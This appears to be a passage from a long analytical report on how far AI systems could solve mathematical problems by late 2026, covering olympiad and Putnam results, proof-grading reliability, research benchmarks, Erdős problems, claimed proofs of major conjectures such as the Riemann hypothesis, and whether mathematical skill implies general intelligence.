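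In July 2026, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media company, each announced a perfect score of 42 points for their systems, Celia and dots-note-3.0. Only seven of the 666 students scored 42, according to The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026). The companies received the problems after the students had finished and had to submit solutions by a deadline. The rules barred people from giving hints, editing answers or choosing among several solutions, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *نموذجا ذكاء اصطناعي صينيان يحلّان مسائل أولمبياد الرياضيات بلا خطأ* (2026).

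Jurnalul states that the olympiad's organisers graded both entries. That is probably true, but The Straits Times and Asharq Al-Awsat quote only the companies. A year earlier, by contrast, the olympiad's president confirmed Google's score himself. Asharq Al-Awsat adds that neither company had published enough detail for outsiders to compare the computation or the number of attempts.

Xiaohongshu's entry also had help from software. In *Dots studio releases dots3-note Preview*, van Weelie (2026) reports that the company built a harness that had a version of its model generate proofs recursively and use tools to evaluate and improve them. In August, Xiaohongshu publicly released a different version without this harness, so users should not expect it to score 42.

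The best evidence for a strictly text-only system comes from a test that was not officially graded. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that the model wrote four independent solutions to each of the six problems, with no tools and no harness, using up to 256,000 tokens each. A panel of three AI models accepted all 24. Opus 5 could not have memorised the solutions, because the contest took place in mid-July and the model's knowledge ended in May.

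Two of the three judges were Anthropic models, and the third was Gemini 3.1 Pro. A proof passed only if all three accepted it, but AI judges can be lenient. When MathArena had models grade proofs from another olympiad, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave Claude Opus 4.6's work 66%, but the score after human review was 47%. The six proofs that human experts also read, one per problem, therefore deserve more weight than the other 18. Anthropic had decided in advance which six the experts would read, and they gave each one 7 out of 7.

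The investor Deedy Das reported 42 points for four more systems, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI. According to Jurnalul, agents based on Claude did all the grading, so these scores add little evidence.

### What a proof has to do

Problem 1 of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) shows what graders look for. Let k and d be positive whole numbers. The task is to prove that for every large enough odd number n, the digits of n^k in base 2n are all greater than d. In base 14, for example, a number is a sum of ones, fourteens, 196s and so on, and each digit can be anything from 0 to 13.

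The case k = 2 is easy. With n = 7, the base is 14 and 49 = 3 × 14 + 7, so the digits are 3 and 7. With n = 101, the base is 202 and 10,201 = 50 × 202 + 101, so the digits are 50 and 101. In general, for odd n, the digits of n² are (n − 1)/2 and n, and both exceed any given d once n is large enough. An even n fails because the last digit is 0, as with 8², which is 4 × 16 + 0 in base 16.

A few examples like these would convince most people but earn few marks, because the problem is about every k. One complete proof uses the last j digits of n^k in base 2n, where j is at most k. These digits form the remainder when n^k is divided by (2n)^j. Both n^k and (2n)^j are multiples of n^j, so the remainder is too. It can't be zero, because n^k is odd and (2n)^j is even, so it is at least n^j.

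The j-th digit from the right is this remainder divided by (2n)^(j − 1), rounded down, so it is at least n / 2^(j − 1), rounded down. There are at most k digits, since n^k is smaller than (2n)^k. So once n is at least 2^(k − 1) × (d + 1), every digit is greater than d.

Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *Proof or Bluff?*, gave this problem and the other five on the exam to eleven models. The May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 earned full marks on Problem 1 in all four attempts. Most of the other models did badly on it, although it was one of the two easiest problems. A common fault, as just described, was to check small cases and assert that the pattern continues.

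Problem 5 separates the answer from the proof even more clearly. Each entry in a row of Pascal's triangle is raised to the power k, and the sum of the results is divided by the number of entries. The task is to find every k for which this gives a whole number for every row. The row 1, 2, 1 gives 4/3 for k = 1, 6/3 for k = 2, 10/3 for k = 3 and 18/3 for k = 4. So k = 1 and k = 3 fail, and a natural guess is that exactly the even numbers work.

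The guess is right and would get full marks if only the final answer were graded. The proof that every odd k fails takes one line, since 2^k then leaves a remainder of 2 on division by 3, so 2^k + 2 leaves a remainder of 1. The hard part is proving that every even k works for every row, and the best model averaged 0.3 points out of 7. One model, QwQ, correctly found that all even numbers satisfy the condition but gave its final answer as just "2". Petrov and colleagues attribute this to reinforcement learning on checkable answers, which teaches a model to end with a single boxed result even when the question asks for something else.

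### From "Proof or Bluff" to 2026

Petrov's team ran their first tests within hours of the problems' release, before solutions could enter any training data. Each model attempted every problem four times. Two of the four judges marked each solution. All four had competed for their countries at the international olympiad or reached the last stage of selection.

Seven of the eleven models, including o1-pro and o3-mini, scored under 5%, at a time when the leading models matched top contestants on the AIME. Together they wrote 168 solutions, and only one earned full marks. The other four models scored between 19% and 30%, mostly on Problems 1 and 4. Gemini 2.5 Pro, at about 25%, was the only one of these four released before the contest. *Beyond Benchmarks*, which shares several authors with the study, puts the best score by a model released before the contest at just under 5%, so the two papers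 differ on whether Gemini belongs in that group.

The models were good at algebra and arithmetic, and their most common errors were in logic. They skipped crucial steps by calling them trivial, and they often tried the same wrong approach in all four attempts. Students who fail to solve an olympiad problem usually know it, but these models almost always claimed success. The only exceptions the judges noted were two attempts in which o3 admitted that it could not produce a rigorous solution.

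The models also marked proofs poorly. When o3-mini graded its own proofs using the marking scheme and a correct solution, it awarded itself 19.5 points out of 42, whereas the human judges had given it 0.9.

By the spring of 2026, this gap between answers and proofs had closed for the strongest models. On the 2026 USAMO, GPT-5.5 scored 98.2%, or about 41 points out of 42. A jury of AI models marked the solutions first, and MathArena's staff then reviewed every one but hardly changed the scores. GPT-5.4 working alone graded nearly as accurately as people. Graders found GPT-5.4's proofs easier to follow than those of other models. Qwen3.5-397B left out important details, and GLM 5 wrote long paragraphs that were hard to parse.

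In 2026, some models with high scores on final answers still did worse on proofs. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 78% on MathArena's final-answer contests but got 47% on the proof-based USAMO. DeepSeek-v4-Pro, the best open model, got 76% and 61%. GPT-5.5, however, did better on the proofs than on the final answers. These comparisons are rough because the problems differ.

Models found formal proofs much harder than prose proofs. On ArXivLean, a set of 41 statements from recent research papers, GPT-5.5 scored only 17% in May 2026, even though it could run Lean and search its libraries. Proving a single statement can require thousands of lines, and much of the background may not exist in Lean. According to *Beyond Benchmarks*, the score shows what models can do in Lean with a reasonable budget, and it should rise as models improve and Lean matures.

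### Textbook and examination problems

There is less evidence on textbook problems than on contest problems, partly because textbooks have no official jury and no new set of problems every year. Many exercises have long been online with solutions, so a good score may partly reflect memorization. The more advanced exercises ask for proofs, which take a lot of work to grade.

There is little doubt that a verbal-only AGI could solve most school-level problems. In 2025, Petrov and colleagues already described GSM8K (word problems) and MATH (competition exercises) as effectively solved.

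The Putnam Competition, a twelve-problem contest for university students in North America, is the closest test of undergraduate mathematics with official grading. MathArena arranged for the official jury to mark AI systems' solutions to the December 2025 paper, and the jury knew that machines had written them. DeepSeek-v3.2-Speciale, using a harness designed for writing proofs, scored 86%, which would have placed it among the top three human participants.

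Putnam problems are harder than nearly all undergraduate homework, so a system that solves most of them should be able to show that a given sequence converges or find the eigenvalues of a matrix. But the Putnam covers a fairly small part of a mathematics degree, mainly calculus, algebra, number theory and combinatorics. Putnam results provide little evidence of how well a system would do on exercises in, for example, algebraic topology, which often require handling definitions correctly more than finding a trick.

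The graduate-level exercises that Google gave Aletheia are closer to what a doctoral student faces. Aletheia solved about half of them in early 2026, and later models have improved a great deal on harder questions. These models would probably do well on a qualifying examination, the written test that many doctoral students must pass, but contest scores don't show this as a marked examination paper would.

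The narrow claim about homework therefore looks true for school, very likely true for the first years of university, and plausible beyond that, though it has been less well measured there.

### Research-level questions with known answers

Some tests have answer keys but use questions much harder than any textbook exercise. For ArXivMath, a language model turns results from the abstracts of new research papers into questions with a definite answer, and a person reviews them. GPT-5.5 got 74% on the questions from the first four months of 2026. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 got 90.8% on the 49 questions from June without tools and 91.3% with them. This small difference supports the text-only forecast.

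Anthropic ran that test itself, and its method had given an earlier Claude model a higher score than MathArena's method did. But MathArena's score for GPT-5.6 Sol on the June questions was 86.7%, which is not much lower.

Problems with an answer key are also guaranteed to have an answer. BrokenArXiv, a related test, is built from false statements and so lacks that guarantee. In May 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 66% on ArXivMath but 16% on BrokenArXiv, where it accepted about five in six false claims. GPT-5.5 scored 72% on BrokenArXiv, far ahead of every other model tested.

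Results also depend on which problems are chosen. In July, Asharq Al-Awsat cited a recent study in which every model tested scored below 10% on 25 private research problems.

Models also failed almost completely at first on FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of Epoch AI's collection. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that when the tier launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5%, or two or three of the original 50 problems. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. It then solved the only remaining problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

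The two scores come from different versions of the test, because Epoch AI corrected faulty problems in June 2026 and cut the tier to 43 problems. This change explains little of the rise, since adding seven failures to bring the set back to 50 would still leave a score of about 84%.

Tier 4 uses final-answer grading, so a good guess can earn credit. Unlike with most research questions, the people who wrote the problems already knew the answers. Within those limits, the result extends the narrow claim well beyond textbook problems, to ones that would take a specialist a long time.

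The table lists the best results for each class of problem.

| Class of problem | Best result | Date | Grader | Tools allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School exercises (GSM8K, MATH) | "Effectively solved" | 2025 | Comparison with known answers | Varied |
| AIME 2026 | 100%, Claude Opus 4.8 | June 2026 | MathArena, final answers | Not stated |
| HMMT, February 2026 | 97%, GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | MathArena, final answers | Not stated |
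| USAMO 2026 | 98.2%, GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | AI jury with human review | Not stated |
| International olympiad 2026, official grading | 42/42, Huawei and Xiaohongshu | July 2026 | Olympiad's graders, by press and company accounts | Xiaohongshu used tools to check proofs; Huawei's not stated |
| International olympiad 2026, company test | 42/42, Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | Three AI judges; human experts for 6 of 24 proofs | None |
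| Putnam 2025 | 86%, DeepSeek-v3.2-Speciale in a harness | December 2025 | Official jury | Proof-writing harness; other tools not stated |
| Doctoral exercises | About half solved, Aletheia | Early 2026 | Google's internal test | Not stated |
| Research questions with known answers (ArXivMath, June 2026) | 90.8% without tools, 91.3% with, Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | Anthropic, final answers | Both versions tested |
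| FrontierMath Tier 4, corrected set | 97.6%, GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Final answers | Not stated |

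## Results on unsolved problems

Many of the problems that people pose have no known answer, unlike those in FrontierMath. During 2026, AI systems went from solving a few neglected open problems to producing claimed solutions to some of the most famous problems in mathematics. But wherever the number of open problems attempted is public, the systems solved only a minority of them.

### Erdős problems, new and old

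Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, keeps the public list of Erdős problems. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the list contained 1,217 problems in September 2026, 652 of them unsolved. Many never attracted much attention and can be solved with modest effort, while others are central to their subfields.

Google tested Aletheia on 700 Erdős problems marked as open on Thomas Bloom's list. After mathematicians discarded flawed proofs and answers that misread the problem, 13 correct answers remained, an early success rate of just under 2%. A correct answer may not be new, because Bloom lists a problem as open until he hears of a solution, as happened with Problem 397.

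*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) builds on a remark by the mathematician Terence Tao to describe a range of AI solutions. At one extreme, the model reproduces a solution from the literature. At the other, it combines known results and techniques in a way that can amount to legitimate research. It is often hard to judge where a solution falls in this range, and Lean cannot help because it checks whether a proof is correct, not whether it is new.

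AlphaProof Nexus, another Google DeepMind system, writes its proofs in Lean and uses the error messages to repair them. The Russian-language *Агент Google DeepMind решил 9 открытых математических задач Эрдёша* (2026) reports that the system solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems (2.5%), for a few hundred dollars of computation each. Two of the nine had been open for 56 years. The system also proved 44 of 492 conjectures (8.9%) from an online encyclopedia of number sequences. A simpler agent, which only alternated between writing proofs and checking them, later solved the same nine Erdős problems but cost more on the hardest. The successes came in areas where Lean's library is well developed, and problems that need extensive new theory remained too hard.

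Models did worse on problems that specialists had seriously tried and failed to solve. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* introduced 14 of these in a pilot set called Open Problems. GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think could generally solve variants with known solutions, but they showed little promise on the originals. Sometimes they identified a problem as open and stopped trying to solve it.

### First Proof

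The ten First Proof lemmas fall between exercises and open problems, because their authors had proved them but not published the proofs. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) notes that at least a couple had been open for years before the authors solved them.

The organisers tested public models. According to The Sociable, systems including GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think produced confidently worded proofs of all ten lemmas, but expert reviewers found only two to be correct. The laboratories' own systems did better. OpenAI offered six proofs, though mathematicians soon found possible gaps in at least one.

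Aletheia left four lemmas unanswered in each run. Only one or two of its six answers were wrong, compared with eight of the public models' ten answers. OpenAI's result is harder to interpret because its models worked for a week alongside mathematicians who knew the relevant fields, although the rules required every mathematical idea to come from the AI.

### How a model refuted a conjecture about distances

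In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture. In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart among n points in a plane. Five points form ten pairs, and at most seven of those can be one unit apart (SoylentNews, 2026, reposting Ars Technica). Nobody knows the exact maximum for large n, so mathematicians ask how fast it grows.

Erdős used a square grid. Each grid point corresponds to a complex number a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The point's distance from zero is √(a² + b²). Erdős found a distance that occurs in many directions, then shrank the grid until that distance was 1.

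The distance √65 is an example. The number 65 is 5 × 13, and both primes factor further among the complex numbers, into (2 + i)(2 − i) and (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i). Multiplying one factor from each pair gives a point at distance √65 from the origin, such as (2 + i)(3 + 2i) = 4 + 7i or (2 + i)(3 − 2i) = 8 − i. There are four such products, and rotating each by quarter turns gives 16 points in total, so a grid point away from the edge has 16 neighbours at this distance.

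Each further prime of the right kind doubles the number of neighbours, so 65 × 17 = 1,105 gives 32. But the grid then needs about 17 times as many points to contain the longer distance. The next suitable primes are 29, 37 and 41, so each doubling multiplies the number of points by a larger factor. The number of neighbours therefore grows more slowly than any fixed power of the number of points. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do substantially better.

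The model did better by using richer number systems. In a system that contains √2 as well as i, the point 3 + 2√2i is as far from zero as 4 + i, since 9 + 8 = 16 + 1 = 17. The prime 17 then gives two independent choices of factor instead of one, which doubles the number of neighbours twice. In still richer systems, one prime can give a great many doublings, so larger primes are not needed.

But richer systems also require more points. In The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed*, Will Sawin of Princeton explains that the model kept the scale fixed and moved to a richer system at every step. The more natural approach, taking larger and larger pieces of one rich system, only leads back to Erdős's bound. Class field theory, a specialised part of number theory, supplies an endless series of systems in which the increase in points required for each doubling stays limited.

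Suppose that doubling the number of neighbours requires 2^70 times as many points. Each doubling of the number of points then increases the number of neighbours by about 1% (a factor of 2^(1/70)). Sawin gives roughly this gain for the real construction. On Erdős's grid, the gain from each doubling shrinks towards zero as the grid grows.

Nine mathematicians from outside OpenAI verified and shortened the proof, so this result is secure. It refutes the conjecture but does not fully answer Erdős's question, because the best known upper limit, from 1984, is still well above what the new construction achieves.

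### A test with a fixed budget

In July Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions, which he said Claude Fable 5 had discovered. In August OpenAI released ten further results. Adamczewski and Bloom repeat Tao's objections to such evidence. Companies announce successes but not failures, so nobody can work out a success rate. They also often do not disclose how many attempts they made or what these cost, and they leave it unclear how much mathematicians helped.

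Bloom therefore chose 68 conjectures from the open problems on his list, looking for the most difficult and interesting. He required that a human solution to each would deserve a paper in a high-level journal, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Each model got one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. The models worked through text but could run code, use Lean and consult an offline collection of 476,000 papers. Only a complete proof or disproof in Lean counted.

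GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, or 3%. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Astra reached a total of five in further attempts with larger budgets. All the attempts together cost over $220,000.

Astra's results depended much more on the problem than on luck. It solved Problem 74 in all six attempts and Problem 126 in all four. It made 172 attempts at the problems it never solved. If its average chance of success on those attempts had been even 2%, it would have had about a 97% chance of solving at least one.

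Requiring proofs in Lean makes the test harder than solving the mathematics alone. The written disproof of the unit distance conjecture is 18 pages long, but Epoch AI reports that the later Lean version has 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep theorem that the proof cites. A model could therefore find a proof but run out of money while translating it into Lean.

By 29 October, 17 of the 68 problems had been solved, many of them in a single OpenAI release. So a quarter of a list chosen for its difficulty was solved within about three months.

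### OpenAI's October release

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, all written by an internal model. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, each result took on average about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro use. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) very roughly estimate the cost of this computation at $100 to $1,000 per result.

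According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems, and the model produced something publishable on 372 of them, or about 9%. OpenAI claims full solutions to 63% of the 372 and solutions to special cases of another 27%. That makes about 234 full solutions, or just under 6% of the problems posed. Leech and colleagues note that an earlier OpenAI announcement had given a rate of 45%.

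Not all of the 234 are certain. Leech and colleagues count complete Lean proofs for 42% of the 372 problems, while Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* says about a third of the results came with formal proofs. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) reports that he downloaded all the Lean proofs and checked that they were internally consistent. Within days, OpenAI withdrew three papers, none of which had a Lean proof, and 14 others needed repairs. Leech and colleagues consider repairs normal in frontier mathematics.

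The 6% could also understate what the model can do. Zvi (2026) reports in *New Math from OpenAI* that the model worked mostly from a single prompt, which told it to present a full solution even if the problem was "open". That instruction may have stopped it from giving up as earlier models did. More attempts might raise the rate, although Epoch's experience with Astra suggests the gain could be small. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Andrew Sutherland of MIT says people should treat claims about single prompts as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can replicate the results.

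The result that most impressed number theorists concerns the Riemann hypothesis, the conjecture that all nontrivial zeros of the zeta function have real part 1/2. These zeros were known to have real parts between 0 and 1, but nobody had been able to exclude a strip of any fixed width within that range. The model's 199-page proof excludes real parts above 7/8 and, by symmetry, below 1/8. The standard estimate of the number of primes below x is therefore wrong by at most about x^(7/8). For x = 10^24, that is 10^21, whereas the full hypothesis would give about 10^12.

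This proof probably took far more than three hours of computation, since it did not come from OpenAI's standard procedure. An outsider has replicated its Lean version. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts have unpacked the argument. In The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026), Alex Kontorovich says that a person who had done this would get a Fields Medal at once.

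Other papers in the release are less certain. One claims to settle whether an algorithm can tell which Diophantine equations have solutions in fractions, a question Hilbert asked about whole numbers. It relies on two other new results from the release, and neither had outside confirmation when Leech and colleagues wrote.

### The largest claims

The table shows the status of the most prominent claims in early December 2026.

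| Claim | Announced | Machine check | Outside review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes, OpenAI | 8 September | Lean proof that does not match the paper | Cambridge team thinks the Lean version solves the problem |
| Navier–Stokes, stronger result | 20 November | Lean, but a numerical certificate is missing | None reported |
| Local smoothing, which implies Kakeya | 26 October | Partial | None reported |
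| Exponential Time Hypothesis false | 26 October | Lean, for a slightly weaker bound | Under way |
| Yang–Mills theory exists | 26 October | None public | Five physicists have the proof |
| Riemann hypothesis | 20 November | Lean, with several independent checkers | Lean community accepts it |
| Matrix multiplication exponent is 9/4 | 24 November | Lean, for circuits without division | None announced |
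| Circuit bound inside the matrix proof | Not announced by OpenAI | Not fully checked | None completed |

The Navier–Stokes problem is whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. OpenAI's solution came from an internal model. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found a mismatch between the written proof and the Lean code, though Hansen believes that the code solves the problem. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University claim a stronger result, that a calm fluid can reach infinite speed with no outside force. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026), their proof depends on a numerical certificate that they have not yet released.

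Reports differ on what OpenAI proved on 26 October, but they are compatible because one of the conjectures they name implies the other. Hindustan Times describes a proof of the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. This conjecture says that a set containing a needle pointing in every direction must have the full dimension of the space around it, even if the set's volume is zero. Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* instead names Sogge's local smoothing conjecture, which concerns solutions of the wave equation and implies the Kakeya conjecture.

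The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle in which one must set n variables to true or false to satisfy a list of conditions on three variables each. Trying every combination takes 2^n steps. A better algorithm might reduce the exponent to a fraction of n, such as n/100, but the hypothesis says that there is some fraction below which no algorithm can go in the worst case. OpenAI published an algorithm that supposedly breaks this limit. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* explains that the algorithm is still too slow to settle the P versus NP problem. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who proposed the hypothesis, are organising the review with Ryan Williams of MIT.

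The Yang–Mills claim is the hardest for outsiders to assess, because a committee of five physicists is keeping the 1,147-page proof private until they are convinced it is correct. The Millennium problem requires a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underpins particle physics, exists in a rigorous sense and has a "mass gap". OpenAI claims to have proved only existence.

In these October cases, experts check and explain the output, and OpenAI says it will leave them the academic credit for the explanations. The human contribution to the Riemann proof was larger. Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude then supplied key steps, including the length of a crucial chain of transformations. Alpöge admits that he is not an expert in those parts and that his summary of them might make no sense.

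Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that independent mathematicians ran several proof-checkers on the code the next day and found every step valid. According to Hindustan Times, no outsider had reported confirming that the Lean statement is the Riemann hypothesis in the days after the announcement. McBurnett wrote on 30 November that the Lean community had certified the proof within a day, which presumably included checking the statement. James Maynard of Oxford put his confidence at 98% or 99%.

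Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, released a rival, incomplete 900-page proof on the same day. He had worked on it for nearly 12 years without AI. Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* quotes his former supervisor, Brian Conrad, who calls the proof credible and without major gaps.

The matrix result concerns how quickly the work of multiplying two n-by-n grids of numbers must grow as n increases. The textbook method takes about n³ steps, and many experts hoped the exponent could be lowered almost to 2. OpenAI's October release lowered the exponent to 9/4, and its 111-page November preprint claims that it cannot go lower. For n = 1,000, the textbook method needs a billion multiplications, while the claimed minimum is about 2.8 million. The result does not make computers faster, because it does not provide a practical method.

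The proof uses an apparently unrelated task, checking whether a list contains any item twice. *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* (Kasanmascheff) explains that a faster way to multiply matrices would make it possible to compress many separate checking networks into one. The Russian-language *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026) adds that the compressed network would be smaller than the lower limit for such checks, which is a contradiction. The mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun claims that the exponent of matrix multiplication is 2, which conflicts with OpenAI's claim, so at least one of them is wrong.

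While reading the preprint, Williams and Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University noticed that this lower limit would itself be a major discovery. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*, the proof shows that a circuit checking n items needs at least n(log n)^a logic gates, for some positive constant a. Earlier lower limits for general circuits on comparable problems had never grown faster than n. OpenAI had not mentioned this, and Zamir is unsure whether anyone there had noticed. A separate preprint of 4 December states a bound of this kind but has not been peer-reviewed.

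### New ideas, or recall and search?

Mathematicians disagree about whether models produce new ideas or succeed through broad knowledge and many attempts. Bloom's comments on the unit distance disproof support the second view. He writes that to find it, a person had to spend serious time on the problem, bet against Erdős's opinion, want to translate the construction into other number systems, and know class field theory well. Few people would have met all four conditions, but a model that has broad knowledge and keeps trying could. Ars Technica also reports that the model applied existing ideas and pioneered no new technique. But Sawin says that no human had found it obvious why the crucial switch between number systems works.

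The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?* calls for a control experiment to test whether older models could also find the disproof. If they could, the result would not show that the new model was smarter, and might instead reflect a broad search across Erdős problems, better prompting or an unusually easy problem. A mathematician soon got the public GPT-5.5 Pro to reproduce the disproof. Mediafax's *OpenAI susține că a rezolvat o problemă matematică* reports a November study in the journal *PNAS* in which the same model reproduced it autonomously in eight attempts. These reproductions weaken the case for a sudden leap in ability, but they also mean that a public model could solve a famous open problem before anyone thought to ask it.

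The October release is harder to attribute to a search for lucky examples. Only 78 of its 372 results are counterexamples, and most of the others prove or disprove general statements, although a model can also search among proof strategies. The partial result on the Riemann hypothesis seems to mix new and existing methods. Leech and colleagues say that it introduces a new sieve, a method for counting primes, but that the paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. The number theorist Frank Calegari says that no one had imagined proving such a strong intermediate result without proving the full hypothesis.

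Specialists tend to be more impressed when the problem is from their own field. Henry Yuen, a quantum computing researcher, writes in Yuen (2026), *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, that OpenAI's August results affected him in a way that the Erdős problems had not, because one of them addressed a question he had worked on for a couple of years as a student. In Aaronson (2026), *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson says he had expected any proof that the matrix exponent exceeds 2 to be nearly as hard as P versus NP.

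The proof of the Riemann hypothesis should be the best test. Tao said in March that mathematicians value the problem partly because they expect a solution to need a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between distant fields. But nobody yet knows whether the proof's 17 million lines contain either. Kevin Buzzard, a Lean expert at Imperial College London, says that mathematicians do not know why the theorem is true. Steven Strogatz of Cornell gives much of the credit to Alpöge, whom he compares to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse.

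The forecast is only that a machine will solve problems, so a proof assembled from known techniques counts fully. Originality matters more for predicting how far the success will extend. If models mainly recombine what people have written, they should do best on problems that existing tools can solve and worst on those that require a new theory.

### What the results add to a claim about "most"

If the claim includes open problems, it was still false in December 2026. Where the number of problems attempted is known, success rates run from about 2% to 9%. The quarter of Bloom's list that was solved was the combined work of everyone who tried. Famous problems hardly change this conclusion, because the Riemann hypothesis counts as one problem, just like an obscure conjecture about a number sequence.

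None of these lists is a random sample of the problems people pose. OpenAI picked its own 4,000 problems, and Bloom picked the hardest he could find. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) observes that AI's greatest mathematical successes had come from Erdős's problems, which have unusual features. The list also needs a fixed date, because problems stop being open once somebody solves them, so a model always scores zero on the problems that are still open.

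By a rough calculation, a system that solved every competition problem but no open one would score about 18% on the combined Left to Solve and MATH problems. Solving 6% of the open problems too would raise the score to about 23%, and passing 50% would require solving about 39% of them. Reaching that level within five years no longer seems absurd after what happened to Bloom's list, although the remaining problems are presumably harder than those solved first.

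## Whether solving mathematics requires general intelligence

A system might solve most of the mathematical problems that people pose and still fall well short of AGI, so the forecast could be right about the mathematics but wrong about the kind of machine that does it. Daniel Reeves posted a question about this possibility on Manifold, *Superhuman mathematical problem solving before 2030, assuming no AGI yet?* He writes there that until recently he would have predicted that only an AGI could answer any question a team of Fields medallists can, and that it will be "another big update" for him if a system short of AGI does so.

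### The argument from mathematics to AGI

The old argument has two premises. The first is that hard mathematical problems require open-ended reasoning, which means finding a way forward when no known procedure applies. The second is that open-ended reasoning is general intelligence. If both are true, a machine that solves hard mathematical problems must be an AGI.

"Open-ended" reasoning can mean finding new approaches within mathematics or in any subject. Hard mathematical problems may well require the narrower ability, but a machine could have it and still be very bad at negotiating a lease. The broader ability is more or less general intelligence, but it is unclear why mathematics should require it.

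Chess is the usual counterexample. Programs beat grandmasters mainly by examining huge numbers of positions, though Reeves recalls that people used to think playing at that level would take an AGI. Strong players describe their games in terms of plans and judgement, so people naturally assumed that a machine would need these too. Until 2022, Reeves himself was wrongly sure that everyday reasoning and explaining jokes would require AGI.

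One trader on Reeves's question complained that the criteria for AGI keep changing. Reeves replied that he is looking for the simplest task that only an AGI could do, and that candidates such as chess, jokes and perhaps all of mathematics keep turning out to be too easy. That is a fair answer, but someone who rules out each task as soon as a machine does it will never find out that AGI has arrived.

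Chess is also an imperfect precedent, because a chess program only plays chess. *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, as the source for the claim that the model that disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture was a general one, which the company had not fine-tuned for mathematics. The disproof therefore came from a machine with broad abilities, even if it is much better at some things than at others.

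### Knowledge in place of ideas

Daniel Litt gives a reason to doubt that hard problems require open-ended reasoning from a machine, even if they require it from people. In his interview with Epoch AI, he points out that a person who is stuck often has to guess that some intermediate result exists and then prove it, which takes a lot of reasoning. A model trained on the literature may be able to solve the same problem mostly by recalling that result.

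FrontierMath's problems are rated for the background knowledge they need, the length and fiddliness of the solution, and creativity. Epoch AI found that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think did worse on problems that needed more background or more work, but its scores did not correlate with the creativity rating. GPT-5 and other models showed the same pattern. Either the models handled problems that require creativity as well as those that don't or, as Litt suspects, they could solve many of the problems rated as creative without being creative.

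The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is harder to explain this way. Levent Alpöge's account, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Zvi, 2026), describes one of Claude's contributions. A known proof of a simpler version of the hypothesis relies on how many times a function is zero at a point. For example, x² has a double zero at 0 because both it and its derivative, 2x, are zero there. Whole numbers have no derivative, so the method has no obvious counterpart for primes. Alpöge and Claude imitated repeated zeros with a chain of transformations called theta lifts. Claude suggested that for a sum over numbers up to X, the chain should have √X links, or 1,000 links for numbers up to a million.

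Alpöge expected this suggestion to astonish other mathematicians. If his account is right, the suggestion looks like open-ended reasoning within number theory, although he had chosen the direction and the proof uses a great deal of existing mathematics. So the premise about open-ended reasoning may hold for some of the hardest problems, but it is probably false for exercises and most contest problems, for which models can rely on known methods. Neither case shows that models' ability extends beyond mathematics.

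### Does mathematical skill carry over to other work?

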